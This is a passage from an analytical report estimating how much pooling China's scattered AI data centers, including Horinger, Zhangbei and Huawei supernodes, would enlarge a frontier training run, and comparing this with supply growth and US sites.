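If Horinger instead joined five sites with different makes of chip and 10,000 H100-equivalents each, the pool would have 131,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.62 times the computing power of Horinger alone.

A reasonable guess for a pooled run's relative efficiency is about 80%. The Shanghai laboratory's nine mixed clusters lost about 6% of their time to exchanging parameters. Some learning is also lost when sites train separate copies of the model. In Google's results, this loss was equivalent to roughly 10% of the computation for four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model and 20% for eight copies of a smaller one. If the loss is 15% for six sites, and lost learning is treated as lost speed, the relative efficiency is 0.94 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80. Dividing the model's layers among makes of chip might be about as efficient. When the laboratory tested this with four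 makes, it reached 77% of the chips' combined speed with a small batch and over 100% with a large one, although the test used a data-center network.

gain = 131,000 ÷ 81,000 × 0.80 ≈ 1.3

Lower utilization at the small sites would remove most of this gain. If they reached 20% while Horinger reached 35%, they would contribute as much as 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 50,000, and the gain would be a factor of less than 1.1. This could easily happen, since the software for Chinese chips is buggy, poorly documented and unstable, according to Blablová and Rahman.

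Sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are also rarer than sites with 10,000 chips. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, Guangdong, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. Alibaba's chips average about 0.15 H100-equivalents each, according to a count by ChinaTalk, so the site may have only about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Five such sites would add 9% to Horinger's computing power, and if the pool ran at 80% relative efficiency, it would be slower than Horinger alone. Five sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would need about a quarter of all the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chip makers other than Huawei.

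### Every AI chip in China

The official national total of 2,185 EFLOPS gives an upper limit, though an absurd one. It equals about 2.2 million H100s, or 27 Horingers.

Nobody has tested anything like such a pool. If we arbitrarily assume a relative efficiency of 50%, the gain would be about 14-fold, and the run would reach 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Colossus 2, which has 1.11 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, could perform the same amount of computation alone in that time at 35% utilization.

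Using other counts of China's chips would change the limit without making it more realistic. ChinaTalk finds about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, or 22 Horingers. ServerNews reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million, including about 1 million in foreign clouds. The remaining 3.6 million would equal 44 Horingers.

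Most of these chips are in use for other work or sit in very small sites. Global Times describes a center in the town of Lichuan that offers about 150 PFLOPS to tourism, government and aerospace customers. If that is a 16-bit figure, adding Lichuan to Horinger would raise the total by 0.2%, which would help only if the link slowed the rest of the run by less than that. If we count only the 128,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are used for training, the whole country has 1.6 times Horinger's computing power, before any loss from linking the sites.

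A pool of Huawei's supernodes is less far-fetched. According to ServerNews, Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, the commercial name for the 384-chip system, into operation. A thousand of them hold 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 292,000 H100s. At 80% relative efficiency, the gain over Horinger would be 2.9. The systems all use the same chip, but many customers rely on them, and all of those customers would have to give up their machines for months.

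### How the results change

The table shows the gain over Horinger alone at different relative efficiencies. The last column gives the point at which pooling stops helping.

| Pool | Computing power compared with Horinger | Gain at 50% | Gain at 80% | Gain at 95% | Break-even efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger and five sites like Shaoguan | 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 92% |
| Horinger and Zhangbei | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 72% |
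| Horinger and five sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 62% |
| Two sites like Horinger | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 50% |
| 1,000 Huawei supernodes | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 28% |
| National total | 27 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 4% |

If utilization is the same everywhere, it doesn't change the gain from pooling, but it does change the size of the run. The next table shows the computation done in 100 days, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

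| Utilization | Horinger alone | Two equal sites at 95% | Horinger and five smaller sites at 80% | National total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 24 |
| 35% | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 33 |
| 45% | 3.1 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 42 |

Two sites at 18% utilization, slightly above the 16% or less that LongCat-2.0 probably averaged, would do no more than one site at 35%.

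### Five months of frontier growth

The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI data that Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give four to five times a year, and McGuire gives 4.2 times since 2018. At fivefold growth, a gain is worth

months = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(5)

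A gain of 1.9 is therefore worth 4.8 months, or 5.4 months at McGuire's rate. The gain of 1.3 from five smaller sites is worth about two months.

Pooling also provides this gain only once. To keep up with fivefold annual growth through pooling alone, a company that starts with one site would need five equal sites after a year and 25 after two, even with no loss of efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a 1.9-fold gain equals about six and a half months of that growth.

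Matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 data centers the size of Horinger with no loss of efficiency, 15 at 95% efficiency and 17 at 80%. Even with no loss, those 14 would need as much computing power as Huawei produces in 15 months at its estimated 2026 rate. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than China's entire official total.

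American companies can also pool their sites. OpenAI uses both the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's site in Atlanta, with 769,000. If it could use all of both sites at 95% relative efficiency, a pooled run could be 1.7 times as large as one at Abilene alone, which is almost as large a gain as pooling two sites the size of Horinger would provide. Pooling would therefore do little to close the gap between the countries if companies in both did it.

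### Longer runs and larger sites

Running one site for 190 days instead of 100 is the easiest way to match the computation of two sites at 95%. It needs no link and no second owner. Heffernan, again citing Epoch AI, reports that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so developers already do this to some extent. However, the run finishes three months later, and in that time competitors release new models and the run's design becomes outdated.

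Moving the chips into one place would avoid the losses from pooling but is hard to justify if the second site already exists and works well. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China, excluding hardware. At the same cost per megawatt, a new hall for Horinger's 170 megawatts of equipment would cost about $1 billion. At the chip rental prices used for the link estimates, avoiding a 5% loss on a 90-day run across two such sites would save roughly $30 million to $115 million. A company would need nine to 35 such runs to recover the building cost.

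The chips would also be idle during the move. If their useful life is five years, three months out of service would lose 5% of it, about the same loss as running them at 95% relative efficiency for all five years.

Filling empty space at Horinger would be cheaper. If its racks are only 76% full, as Epoch AI assumes, they have room for another 26,000 H100-equivalents. If the owners of the five smaller sites moved about half of their chips there, Horinger's computing power would grow by 32%. That is slightly more than the 29% from linking all five sites, and even chips of different makes could communicate over a data-center network. But Horinger's buildings may have less space than the district average suggests, and the local governments that paid for the smaller centers may refuse to send their chips to Inner Mongolia.

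The choice is much simpler for new chips, because the buyer has to put them somewhere anyway. Horinger's Building 2, which Epoch AI expects to open in December 2026, would raise the site's computing power by 28%, about as much as linking the five smaller sites would, without any long-distance traffic. The local government announced in September that the building had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers.

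China has plenty of room to build more data centers. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Ulanqab has 89 data centers in operation or planned and commitments for about 15 gigawatts. New sites there usually take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction around Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in China's large cities.

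If builders filled those 15 gigawatts the way Huawei filled Horinger, Ulanqab would hold about 7 million H100-equivalents, or eight years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. If one Ulanqab site were too small, a company could link it to another in the same city, where network delay would be a minor problem.

Chinese companies can also look for larger sites abroad. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Johor, Malaysia, will have about 490,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026, six times as many as Horinger has. Epoch AI doesn't name the site's user, but ChinaTalk calls a cluster for ByteDance in Johor the biggest uncertainty in its count of foreign computing power.

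American rules and Chinese limits on exporting data are more serious obstacles than latency for Chinese companies that want to use foreign chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can do so because of latency, but latency hardly matters if all the chips in the run are at one site.

### Work that doesn't need a fast link

Distant sites can also contribute to a model without taking part in the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts problems and learns from the scores its answers receive. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, often takes most of the computation. A distant site can generate rollouts with its own copy of the model. It needs new weights from time to time and sends back only the text and the probability the model gave each word.

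The traffic is very small compared with that of cross-site training. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes at 1 byte each. Sending them once an hour takes an average of 3.6 gigabits per second. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token, a site the size of Horinger at 10% utilization would generate about 80 million tokens per second. At 8 bytes for each token and its probability, sending these back adds 5 gigabits per second in the other direction. Splitting a similar model between two such sites as a pipeline required 25 terabits per second each way.

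Rollouts from an outdated copy of the model are less useful, so the main site may have to send new weights more often. Even sending them every five minutes would take only 43 gigabits per second. If the link failed for a few minutes, both sites could keep working.

Chips that add little to a pooled training run may be very good at generating rollouts. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference because its memory is fast. The H20s at Zhangbei count as 32,000 H100-equivalents, but they could be more useful to Horinger for generating rollouts than 32,000 H100s would be.

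The same sites could generate synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another. The text can be sent as ordinary files whenever the network has spare capacity. Smaller sites can sometimes handle a whole stage of training by themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that a team in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. If the cluster had close to 1,000 chips, it was about 1% as large as Horinger.

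Moving inference out of the largest site might help the most. Heffernan estimates that inference makes up about two thirds of all AI computation in 2026. If the same were true at Horinger, sending that work to other data centers would triple the computing power available for training at Horinger. Huawei doesn't publish how it divides the site's chips between training and inference, so the benefit could be much smaller. The national computing network is already designed to schedule jobs across data centers in this way.

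None of this lets a single pre-training run exceed the size of the largest site.

### Is the problem location or supply?

Supporters of pooling can point out that, without it, most of China's chips can't be used in the country's largest possible training run. Horinger has less than 4% of the official national total. A company that needs one very large model can't replace it with many small ones, and the chips are already installed in data centers whose owners are unlikely to move them. Supporters can therefore argue that a 1.9-fold gain without buying new chips is valuable.

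Pooling might matter more than the increase in size suggests, because Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but finds that the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. At fivefold growth a year, a 16-fold gap would correspond to almost 21 months. The institute attributes the smaller lag partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a larger one. A company that already uses its chips so effectively could presumably make good use of a run almost twice as large.

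Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that China can make up for weaker chips by organizing them into supernodes, which are larger systems with fast optical connections and shared memory. The argument is reasonable for supernodes, but the connections inside them are far faster than any link between cities.

The opposing view is that China has too few chips. McGuire argues this most forcefully, saying that Chinese production grows linearly while demand grows exponentially. Pooling can't add to the supply, and it slightly reduces the work the chips do. Two sites working separately do two units of computation, but in a single run at 95% efficiency they do 1.9. The loss is equivalent to leaving 8,100 H100s idle for the whole run. That capacity could be used elsewhere, and Világgazdaság reports that rental prices for AI chips in China are rising.

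We can roughly separate the two effects by comparing the countries' largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. ChinaTalk cites a worldwide total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so the US share would be about 14.4 million. Colossus 2 would have 7.7% of the US total, while Horinger has 3.7% of the Chinese total.

14-fold gap between the largest sites ≈ 6.5 times as much computing power in total × 2.1 times as large a share in one site

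The scattering of chips therefore accounts for about a factor of two, and the shortage of chips accounts for the rest. The figures come from different dates and methods, but newer American figures would probably make location look even less important. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Most would presumably go to American buyers, which would lower Colossus 2's share.

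Changes in supply could easily outweigh any gain from pooling. The Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. This 1.9-fold increase would equal the gain from pooling two equal sites, but it would apply to all of China's AI work. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

McGuire, who opposes such exports, calculates that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in one year and four companies shared them equally, each could build a site with 750,000. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, and one such site would have more than nine times Horinger's computing power. The United States has considered applications to export these chips since January 2026, but ChinaTalk left the pending orders out of its count because nobody had confirmed them.
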